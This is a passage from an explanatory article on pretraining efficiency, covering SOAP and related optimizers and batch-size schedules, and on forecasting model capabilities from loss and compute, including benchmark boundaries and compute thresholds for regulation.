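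Well above the critical batch size, Seesaw no longer matches the cosine schedule because little noise is left for a larger batch to reduce. For example, if every step has a fixed length of 1 and the minimum is 0.3 away, the parameter jumps back and forth across the minimum forever. Only a lower learning rate helps, not more data per step.

Merrill and colleagues' rule multiplies the learning rate by √2 whenever the batch size doubles. Meterez and colleagues argue that repeated increases must eventually make training diverge. The 1-billion-parameter run doubled the batch only twice and stayed stable, so it doesn't test that prediction.

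Seesaw follows an existing schedule, so a developer who uses it with cosine decay still has to choose the run length in advance. *Anytime Pretraining* removes that requirement by using a constant learning rate and averaging the model's weights.

### SOAP, step by step

A better optimizer can also reduce the number of steps. Adam scales the step for each parameter separately, so it can't correct for steep or flat directions that combine several parameters. Suppose the loss is steep when two parameters rise together and almost flat when one rises as the other falls. Both parameters have gradients of similar size, so Adam scales their steps alike. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees lines one up with the steep direction and the other with the flat one, so Adam can scale each correctly.

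SOAP finds such axes for each weight matrix. If G is the gradient of a matrix with m rows and n columns, the optimizer works as follows:

1. It keeps running averages L of GGᵀ and R of GᵀG, which record how the rows and the columns of the gradient vary together.
2. Every f steps, it computes the eigenvectors of L and R. These form two rotation matrices, Q_L and Q_R.
3. At every step, it rotates the gradient: G′ = Q_Lᵀ G Q_R.
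4. It applies Adam to the rotated gradient, using a running average of the squares of its entries.
5. It rotates the resulting update back and moves the weights.

SOAP developed from Shampoo, a 2018 optimizer that also keeps L and R but multiplies the gradient by inverse powers of them. Vyas and colleagues proved that an idealized Shampoo is equivalent to Adafactor run in the rotated axes. This idealized version uses the inverse square root of L and R, averages over the whole dataset and corrects the overall scale. Adafactor is a version of Adam that saves memory by storing only the row sums A and column sums C of the squared gradients. It estimates the squared gradient in row i and column j as A_i C_j divided by the sum of the A's.

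In the rotated axes, this Shampoo divides each entry of the gradient by the square root of λ_i μ_j / Σλ, where λ_i and μ_j are the eigenvalues of L and R, with eigenvectors u_i and v_j. The two methods are therefore identical if A_i = λ_i and C_j = μ_j. A_i is the average of the sum over j of (u_iᵀ G v_j)². Because the v_j form a complete set of perpendicular axes, that sum equals the squared length of u_iᵀG, whose average is u_iᵀ L u_i = λ_i. The same argument for the columns gives C_j = μ_j.

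The proof also helps explain why SOAP still works well with infrequent updates. Computing eigenvectors is slow, so both optimizers do their heavy matrix computations only occasionally. Between these computations, Shampoo keeps its old axes and scaling factors, while SOAP keeps its old axes but updates the scaling factors at every step. When the matrix computations were done at every step, the two optimizers performed about equally well. As the interval grew to 100 steps, Shampoo's performance declined much faster than SOAP's, though both still beat AdamW.

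### How much SOAP saves

Vyas and colleagues tested SOAP on models with 360 and 660 million parameters, trained at the Chinchilla ratio of tokens to parameters. With batches of 2 million tokens, SOAP needed at least 40 percent fewer steps and 35 percent less time than AdamW, and about 20 percent fewer steps and 20 percent less time than Shampoo. In a test on the smaller model with batches of 256,000 tokens, SOAP needed about 25 percent fewer steps and at least 15 percent less time than AdamW.

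The larger saving was measured at a batch size of 2 million tokens, which is unfavorable to AdamW. According to the Harvard fit, the critical batch size with Adam is about 0.76 million tokens for the smaller model and 1 million for the larger, so AdamW was probably already wasting data. SOAP scales better to large batches, which is an advantage for a developer with many chips, but the 25 percent figure is a better guide for anyone who trains below the critical batch size.

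SOAP also needs more memory than AdamW. For an n × n layer, it stores 7n² numbers, including the gradient, while AdamW stores 3n². In a layer with four times as many rows as columns, the ratio is nearly four to one. Vyas and colleagues tested a reduced version that rotates only the smaller side and uses Adafactor instead of Adam. This version needs less memory than AdamW in standard transformers and still outperformed it, though by less than full SOAP did.

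### Does the advantage shrink as models grow?

The main alternative to SOAP is Muon, which takes the running average of the gradient matrix and makes all its singular values roughly equal, giving every direction in the matrix a similar weight. The original Shampoo makes the same update if it uses only the current gradient. Muon needs less memory than AdamW because it keeps no averages of squared gradients.

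Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, compared eleven optimizers on models with 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters. They tuned each one separately, because an optimizer can look good just by beating a badly tuned AdamW. In one widely used setup, changing only AdamW's learning rate made training twice as fast. The best optimizers, including SOAP and Muon, needed 29 percent fewer tokens than tuned AdamW on the smallest model (a 1.4-fold speedup), but only about 9 percent fewer on the largest (a 1.1-fold speedup).

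The original SOAP study found a speedup of about 1.33 at small batches, which agrees well with the figures for small models. Wen and colleagues also note that the study was one of the few to tune its AdamW baseline separately.

A group at New York University disputes the decline. In *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that SOAP, Muon and Shampoo gave a steady speedup of about 1.4 times on models from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. For this result, they set the learning rate with maximal update parameterization and made weight decay, the small shrinkage of the parameters at each step, inversely proportional to width. When they used the same settings at every size, the advantage quickly disappeared. The infinite-width theory also describes SOAP's rotated gradients poorly at realistic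 widths, which they corrected for by splitting each matrix into blocks of fixed size.

Poorly scaled settings could explain part of the decline. Wen and colleagues extrapolated their settings for 1.2 billion parameters from smaller models and checked them with a full search only for AdamW. But their 1.1 figure comes from training on eight times the Chinchilla amount of data, while Qiu and colleagues trained at the Chinchilla ratio and did not count the optimizer's own arithmetic as compute. Such comparisons are also very sensitive to small differences in loss. Loss falls so slowly with compute that a 2 percent difference can correspond to a 40 percent difference in compute.

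### SOAP or Muon?

The best optimizer depends partly on how much data the model trains on. Wen and colleagues found that Muon was best at one to four times the Chinchilla amount of data, while SOAP and a related optimizer called Kron overtook it at eight times. At 16 times, SOAP still beat Muon on a model with 300 million parameters.

*Factored One-sided Adam-Moment for Practical and Scalable SOAP* (2026) introduces FOAM, a variant of SOAP that uses fewer computing resources, and compares it with the other optimizers. Memory and time per step are reported relative to AdamW on the largest model.

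| Optimizer | Loss, 124M | Loss, 350M | Loss, 760M | Optimizer memory | Time per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 3.370 | 3.040 | 2.847 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Muon | 3.313 | 2.998 | 2.806 | 0.5 | 1.15 |
| SOAP | 3.305 | 2.983 | 2.791 | 4.5 | 2.3 |
| FOAM | 3.309 | 2.991 | 2.796 | 2.25 | 1.17 |

SOAP had the lowest loss at every size, and its lead over AdamW shrank only from 0.065 to 0.056. But if each step takes 2.3 times as long, SOAP must take 57 percent fewer steps to finish in the same time. Larger batches reduce this slowdown, because the optimizer's work per step stays the same while the gradient takes more work to compute. For most developers, Muon is the more practical choice, since it gives most of the improvement with half of AdamW's optimizer memory.

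The largest tests come from the chip company NVIDIA. Khona, Vavre and colleagues (2026), in *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*, found that the standard version of SOAP diverged on a model with 8 billion parameters and very large batches. This version updated its axes every ten steps and left out the current gradient, so the axes lagged behind the rapid changes early in training. Updating them at every step with the current gradient stopped the divergence, and a better estimate of L and R made training even more stable. However, updating at every step gives up the infrequent updates that had kept SOAP's computation manageable.

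On a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters, the modified SOAP had slightly lower loss than Muon for most of the run. Both beat AdamW and stayed stable with batches of up to 100 million tokens, where AdamW got worse. The researchers did not systematically tune a small constant that can affect the stability of both optimizers, so the narrow lead is weak evidence that SOAP is better.

A lower loss also didn't improve every ability. In a 72-billion-parameter model, Muon with doubled batches raised the average coding score from AdamW's 59.0 to 63.5 but lowered the average math score from 84.0 to 80.8.

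NVIDIA includes Muon and SOAP in its open-source library Emerging-Optimizers, and its training framework Megatron-LM can distribute their computation across many chips. Muon has gone further in production than SOAP. Moonshot AI used a variant of Muon to train Kimi K2, a model with about a trillion parameters. The clearest evidence of SOAP's use in industry is NVIDIA's library and experiments.

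## Can this research forecast what AI models will be able to do?

Models with lower loss are usually more capable, but loss predicts capability only roughly. In NVIDIA's 72-billion-parameter comparison, changing the optimizer raised coding scores and lowered math scores.

Even when loss and ability both improve, they can improve at very different rates. Suppose a test question has a 20-token answer and the model gives every correct token the same probability. The model answers correctly only if it produces all 20 tokens.

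| Probability of each correct token | Loss per token | Chance of a correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.223 | 1% |
| 90% | 0.105 | 12% |
| 95% | 0.051 | 36% |
| 98% | 0.020 | 67% |

The first fall in loss of 0.118 adds 11 points to the score, while the smaller remaining fall of 0.085 adds 55. In *Capability Salience Vector*, Ge, Xing and colleagues (2025) describe this gap between loss and ability as the obstacle to applying scaling laws directly to test scores.

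Post-training widens the gap between pretraining loss and capability. According to Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training reinforces the successful attempts. More compute also doesn't guarantee a better model. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes GPT-5's lower training compute to OpenAI's decision to scale up post-training on a smaller model.

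### Predicting one loss from another

David Brandfonbrener and colleagues worked on a narrower problem in *Loss-to-Loss Prediction* (2024). A developer has finished a large run on one dataset and wants to know what would have happened with another. Fitting a new scaling law from scratch would ignore everything the first runs revealed. The researchers instead paired models trained with the same compute on the two datasets and related their losses with a shifted power law:

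L₁ = K(L₀ − E₀)^κ + E₁

L₀ is the loss on the old dataset and L₁ the loss on the new one. E₀ and E₁ are the losses that would remain with unlimited training, and K and κ are fitted constants. The formula follows from ordinary scaling laws. If the excess loss falls as C^(−p) on the old dataset and C^(−q) on the new one, where C is compute, then eliminating C gives a power law between the two excess losses, with exponent κ = q/p.

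With invented values of E₀ = 1.7 for web text, E₁ = 0.8 for code, K = 0.7 and κ = 1.1, a web-text loss of 2.7 corresponds to a code loss of 1.50. If the web-text loss falls to 2.2, the code loss falls to 1.13.

A similar formula, used for loss-to-loss prediction, relates a model's training loss to its loss on other text, including the answers to benchmark questions. Its predictions held at about 20 times the compute of the largest run used to fit it. The method also needs little new data. In one experiment, the researchers had eight runs on ProofPile 2, a collection of mathematical and scientific text, and compared the method with a scaling law fitted to those runs alone. Loss-to-loss prediction can be more accurate when there are so few runs, which makes it useful for choosing training data. But it predicts a loss, so a developer who wants a test score still has to convert the loss into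 one.

The precision-aware scaling laws that Pehlevan co-developed in 2024 treat a model trained with fewer bits per number as if it had fewer parameters. They also predict that rounding a model's weights after training harms its performance more if it was trained on more data, so extra pretraining can eventually make the rounded model worse.

### From compute to test scores

In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, an oral presentation at ICML 2026, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) estimate the score a developer can expect for a given amount of pretraining compute after post-training with current methods. They do this without using loss. They used about 5,000 existing results, mainly from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of models that anyone can download, and tested about 2,400 more models themselves.

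Models with the same pretraining compute can get very different scores, so an average is a poor guide to what good post-training can achieve. The maximum is also unreliable, because a single outlier can set it. One model built on Meta's Llama 3.2 1B scored 0.48 on a set of hard math problems, while the next best model with the same base scored 0.08. Leaked test questions or overfitting to the benchmark could explain such an outlier, though the researchers didn't investigate the cause. The maximum also tends to rise simply because more people submit models.

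The researchers therefore estimated the 98th percentile, the score that only 2 percent of models exceed, and called it the capability boundary. They fitted an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid:

q(z) = y₀ + H / (1 + e^(−(a + bz)))

Here z is the base-10 logarithm of pretraining compute, so each increase of 1 in z means ten times as much compute. The curve starts at a floor of y₀ and rises by at most H. The constants a and b set where it rises and how steeply.

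Zhang and colleagues fitted this curve using a penalty of 0.98 per unit of distance for each model above it and 0.02 for each model below. A model 10 points above the curve therefore counts 49 times as much as one 10 points below, and the total penalty is lowest when about 2 percent of models lie above the curve. Ordinary curve fitting would put the curve through the middle of the scores.

The table shows their estimates for 10^24 operations, about 1.7 times the compute of the Chinchilla run.

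| Benchmark | What it tests | Boundary at 10^24 FLOPs | Change over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following precise instructions | 0.828 | Some early change |
| BBH | Varied reasoning tasks | 0.700 | Stable |
| MMLU-Pro | Academic knowledge and reasoning | 0.563 | Stable |
| MATH Level 5 | Hard competition math | 0.539 | Rising |
| MUSR | Multistep reasoning about stories | 0.535 | Stable |
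| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 0.424 | Stable |

These figures describe open-weight models and the methods of their time. The newest models in the study date from around late 2025 and early 2026, and many are much older.

Post-training matters far more for some benchmarks than for others. On MMLU-Pro, models that had only been pretrained were already close to the boundary, but on MATH Level 5 and IFEval they were well below it. Pretrained models with more compute sometimes scored lower than smaller ones. The boundary for post-trained models rose much more consistently with compute, so compute is a better guide to the score a model can reach after post-training than to its score beforehand.

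### Do the boundaries last?

To test whether the boundaries held over time, Zhang and colleagues divided the leaderboard models into four periods, ending in June, September and December 2024 and March 2025. They fitted a boundary to each of the first three periods and tested it on the next. For BBH, GPQA, MMLU-Pro and MUSR, the share of new models below the boundary stayed within 2 percentage points of the intended 98 percent.

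That result is less precise than it sounds. If 4 percent of new models beat the boundary, twice as many as intended, the error is still only 2 percentage points. In the other direction, the error can never exceed 2 points, even if the boundary is so high that no model comes near it. The researchers also applied their fitting penalty to the new models. This measure detects a boundary that is too high, though it adds only a small penalty for it, and it was stable on the same four benchmarks.

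Taking compute into account improved the predictions only moderately. Averaged over all six benchmarks, the coverage error on new models was 2.2 percentage points for the sigmoid and 3.6 for a constant that ignored compute. The sigmoid's penalty was about 21 percent lower than the constant's. A more flexible curve did no better on coverage, so the sigmoid seems adequate within the range of the data.

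Most of the additional models, which came out between April 2024 and March 2026, also scored at or below the leaderboard boundaries. The main exceptions were in math, where the boundary rose mostly among models with a lot of compute.

A separate fit, based on a model's number of parameters and release date, shows how quickly the boundary rose on math. Between the earliest and latest dates in the data, the estimate for a model with 13 billion parameters rose from 0.03 to 0.94 on MATH Level 5, but only from 0.15 to 0.52 on MMLU-Pro. A model of that size reaches 10^24 operations after about 12.8 trillion training tokens, and the compute-based estimate for math at that budget is 0.539. The two math estimates aren't strictly comparable, because newer models of the same size may have trained on more text, but the gap between 0.94 and 0.539 is large enough to suggest that the lower figure was already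 out of date for the newest models.

Math scores could also rise through contamination, meaning that the training data included the test questions. The researchers checked whether models released after the 2025 AIME, a math competition, did better on it than their scores on an older math test would predict. Across 90 models, they found a small increase that was not statistically significant. This doesn't rule out modest contamination, and the AIME is a different benchmark from MATH Level 5.

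### Extending the curve to larger models

In the test over time, Zhang and colleagues avoided extrapolation by scoring each curve only where the compute of the old and new models overlapped. If the old models went up to 10^24 operations and a new one used 10^25, they left the new one out. This separates the effect of time from the effect of size. Otherwise, a failed prediction could mean either that methods had improved or that the curve had the wrong shape at larger scales.

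But forecasters often want to know what a model larger than any existing one will do, and an S-shaped curve is hard to extend. While scores are still rising, the data contain little information about where they will level off. These two invented curves have a floor of zero and ceilings of 60 and 100 percent:

| Compute (FLOPs) | Ceiling of 60% | Ceiling of 100% |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | 2.8% | 3.4% |
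| 10^23 | 10.9% | 10.9% |
| 10^24 | 30.0% | 30.0% |
| 10^25 | 49.1% | 59.9% |
| 10^26 | 57.2% | 83.9% |

Nobody could reliably tell these curves apart using only models up to 10^24 operations, but at 10^26 they differ by 27 points. The study therefore supports forecasts for models of familiar sizes over the next few months, but not for a model with a hundred times the compute.

Many of the models share the same pretraining, which limits how much their large number helps with this problem. Only 26 base models appeared at least ten times in any of the four periods. Hundreds of variants of Llama 3 8B can show how much post-training matters, but they all have the same pretraining compute.

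For closed commercial models, scores on the hardest GPQA questions rose with compute, and the sigmoid fitted about as well as a more flexible curve. Their scores on MATH Level 5 and a mock AIME did not clearly improve with more compute.

### Sudden jumps and random seeds

A smooth curve could also mislead if abilities appear abruptly. Researchers call an ability emergent when small models lack it and larger ones suddenly have it. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025, first titled *Distributional Scaling Laws for Emergent Capabilities*), Rosie Zhao, Tian Qin, David Alvarez-Melis, Kakade and Saphra offer another explanation for some of these jumps. They trained many models with identical settings but different random seeds, which determine the starting parameters and the order of the data.

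In one task, small transformers learned addition and then had to add longer numbers than they had seen in training. At many model sizes, the runs split into a group that did well and a group that did badly. When the researchers followed individual seeds across sizes, performance rose smoothly for some seeds and jumped suddenly for others. The jumps happened because a run had moved from the bad group to the good one.

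Suppose successful runs score 95 percent and failed runs score 5 percent. If the chance of success at four increasing model sizes is 20, 40, 60 and 80 percent, the average score rises steadily from 23 to 41, 59 and 77 percent. But the median score jumps from 5 to 95 percent between the second and third sizes. A developer who trains one model of each size could see the score jump at any point, or even drop.

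The researchers found similar variation in multiple-choice questions and grammatical generalization. Their results also held with continuous measures of performance, so all-or-nothing scoring can't fully explain them.

This makes a high percentile harder to use as a forecast. If runs split into successes and failures, the 98th percentile jumps as soon as more than 2 percent succeed, even though almost every run still fails. The boundary would correctly show what is possible but greatly overstate what one run is likely to achieve. Nobody knows how often this happens in the largest models. The addition experiments used small models trained for a single task, and repeating a frontier run with many seeds would be far too expensive.

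### Loss and compute in 2026

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's pretraining losses for 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same held-out OpenAI code. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that progress in predicting text is the key to understanding progress in AI, and proposes loss as a measure for comparing developers. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, analyzed the data. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast.

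The exact ratio is uncertain, ranging from about 4 to 10 depending on how METR fits the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). The set of held-out code is small, and Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) reports a concern that the shape of the curve is partly a measurement artifact. The cause of the rapid fall is also disputed. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, gw argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied the accumulated research and computing power all at once. If so, the fall would be partly a one-time recovery.

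Changes in pretraining loss have not always matched changes in ability. OpenAI's pretraining loss changed little in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, but post-training made its models much more capable. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its capability index began to grow about 90 percent faster in April 2024, around the time reasoning models appeared. In 2026, the loss fell much faster, but Techkoll reports that neither Epoch AI's index nor METR's rose correspondingly faster. METR researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use additional output tokens, which affects benchmark scores but not pretraining loss.

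Anthropic responded with its own loss curve in December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) considers loss a good way to forecast a model's strength after pretraining but notes that it leaves out reinforcement learning.

Compute is also an incomplete guide to what models will be able to do. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that much of the recent gain in capabilities came from better algorithms, not only more compute, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with less than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. Better algorithms, such as the optimizer SOAP, get more from the same compute.

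Better data can have the same effect as more compute. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) combined public training recipes and datasets from 2019 to 2025 in small runs of up to 10^19 operations. By 2025, better data had made training 12 times as efficient, and better models had made it 3.7 times as efficient, as measured by scores on fairly easy benchmarks. If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold. Spread evenly over six years, this is only 17 percent a quarter, which a quarter-to-quarter test could easily miss.

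A tenfold gain in efficiency shifts the whole curve of a compute-based forecast to the left by a factor of ten in compute. On the invented curve with a 60 percent ceiling, a model trained with 10^24 operations would then score 49 percent, but a forecaster with the right compute figure and last year's curve would still predict 30 percent. To correct for this, the forecaster would also have to predict the algorithmic progress.

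Zhang and colleagues anticipate this objection. If a new method raises scores at the same compute, more than 2 percent of new models will exceed the old boundary, and researchers should then refit it. They also developed a way to select models for testing, so that refitting requires about 20 percent as much evaluation as testing every model, and as little as 5 percent for GPQA and MUSR. This makes the boundaries practical for monitoring progress, but researchers can refit them only after the better models exist, so refitting can detect a change in training methods but can't forecast it.

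Refitting also requires accurate compute figures, which companies usually keep secret. IT之家 reports that McCandlish said outsiders had generally overestimated the compute behind Claude. If an estimate is ten times too high, the model appears one full step too far to the right, and its training looks less efficient than it was.

Policymakers face a similar problem when they use compute to decide which models to regulate. Anthropic called 10^26 operations a starting point when it supported California's AI safety law, SB 53. Since June 2026, it has recommended a threshold of 10^25, and McCandlish warned that the higher threshold could miss capable models. OpenAI's proposal for common limits starts from loss instead. Neither approach uses Harvard's capability boundaries, and METR's calculation doesn't depend on them either. Lorica, discussing Anthropic's response, notes that a limit on loss could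 give developers a reason to shift effort into reinforcement learning. Abilities gained that way would not show up in the loss.
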